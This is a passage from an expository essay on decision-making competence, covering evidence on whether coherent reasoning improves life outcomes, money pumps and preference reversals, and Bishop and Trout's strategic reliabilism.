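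The most direct evidence on life outcomes comes from a 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, who gave 360 people in the Pittsburgh area six sets of decision problems. They also asked which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, each person had experienced in the past ten years. People with higher scores tended to report fewer bad outcomes. UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a guide to the test, gives the correlation as 0.29, so the scores account for about 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

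Intelligence might instead explain the link between scores and outcomes. The scores correlated 0.61 with a standard test of reasoning about patterns and 0.50 with reading comprehension, and intelligent people may avoid trouble for other reasons. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that the link remained after they adjusted for both tests, socioeconomic status and demographic differences, though no such adjustment is complete. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, explain that they had inferred participants' status from the organizations used to recruit them. Poorer people had much lower scores, and adjusting for status weakened the link considerably.

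The bad outcomes also came before the test, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Being worse at such problems might lead someone to lose a home, but losing a home might also make someone worse at them. A study of children avoids this difficulty, since competence at age 10 or 11 predicted trouble in relationships two years later.

Even if competence improves people's lives, coherence may not be the reason. Two of the six sets of problems measure correspondence. One tests how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, and the other tests how well they know what their peers think is acceptable. Other sets test coherence, for instance by describing the same options as gains and as losses. The overall score combines the two standards, so its link to outcomes cannot show which one matters.

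Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that incoherence itself leaves people worse off. Preference reversals are one way it could. Suppose Sam would pay 5 dollars for lottery ticket B and would sell ticket A for 3 dollars, but prefers A when offered a choice between them. A trader can sell Sam ticket B for 5 dollars, swap it for A, and buy A back for 3 dollars. Sam then has no ticket and is 2 dollars poorer. If Sam never learned, the trader could repeat this forever, which economists call a money pump.

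| What Arkes and colleagues searched for | Articles found | Evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money pumps based on circular preferences | 107 | No case of anyone becoming one |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four tests, in which people mostly learned to limit their losses |
| Reversals caused by an added option | 200 | None |

Studies of framing, in which people choose differently when the wording changes, provided few examples beyond some classroom negotiations that could affect students' grades. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples. They received ten, and only one seemed worth a closer look.

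They add that a lack of evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Almost none of the articles reported a test for costs. In one of the four that did, the number of preference reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades. Arkes and colleagues take this as a sign that people soon learn, but people learned because incoherence was costing them money. In ordinary life, there may be no trader and Sam loses nothing, or the losses may be too scattered for Sam to notice. The searches also left out sunk costs, which can cause losses without a trader. Sam gives up 100 dollars by staying with programme A.

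Inconsistent judgments can also harm people other than those who make them. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 judges and other legal professionals read rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. Their verdicts were guilty 45 per cent of the time when the evidence was stated as probabilities, and 32 per cent when the same evidence was stated as natural frequencies. The jurists lose nothing by this, but a defendant might go to prison because of how an expert chose to present the evidence. Arkes and colleagues accept that consistency matters here, as a means to equal treatment.

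Their evidence that coherence is no guide to accuracy comes mainly from one study. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, most of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. How consistent the answers were under Bayes' theorem did not correlate with how well they matched the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The result is striking, but the sample was small and unusual. That economist resembles the forecaster in the last row of the rain table, who was consistent but started from the wrong figure. Teaching these academics Bayes' theorem would not have given them the medical facts.

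Arkes and colleagues also argue that nobody could be fully coherent. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to check. They say this would take over six years of eight-hour days at one second per pair, but it would take about 156 days. The greater difficulty is that checking pairs isn't enough, because some beliefs, like the car buyer's three preferences, conflict only when taken together. The number of possible groups of beliefs grows far faster than the number of pairs.

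### Judging strategies by their results

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout proposed a standard called strategic reliabilism. They rank ways of reasoning by how accurate they are across a range of problems, how much time and effort they take, and how important the problems are. They value coherence only to the extent that it helps a way of reasoning meet these criteria.

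The importance of a problem can change what a teacher should do. Suppose two lessons each take a doctor an hour. One raises her accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent on a kind of puzzle that she meets once a year. The other raises her accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent on test results, which affect patients and which she interprets 200 times a year. The first lesson would have the larger effect in an experiment, but it would give her an average of 0.3 more right answers a year, compared with 20 from the second.

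By this standard, few people need a lesson on puzzles like Linda's. Doctors should learn natural-frequency trees, because they often interpret test results and the trees are quick to draw. Almost everyone should learn to ignore sunk costs and to ask for a comparison group, since those rules take little effort and apply to many important decisions. A simple heuristic is worth teaching when tests on new cases have shown that it is about as accurate as a slower method. Neither normative training nor teaching heuristics is therefore better in general.

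Accuracy is hardest to apply as a standard where nobody can check the answers. Hospital records can show whether a rule picks out the patients who have sepsis, but not whether a patient should accept a higher risk of death for a better quality of life. Suppose she chooses surgery when the doctor says that 90 per cent of patients survive it, and refuses when he says that 10 per cent die. Neither choice is inaccurate, but the inconsistency may be the only sign that she has not yet decided what she wants, and a doctor who cares about her wishes has a good reason to point it out.
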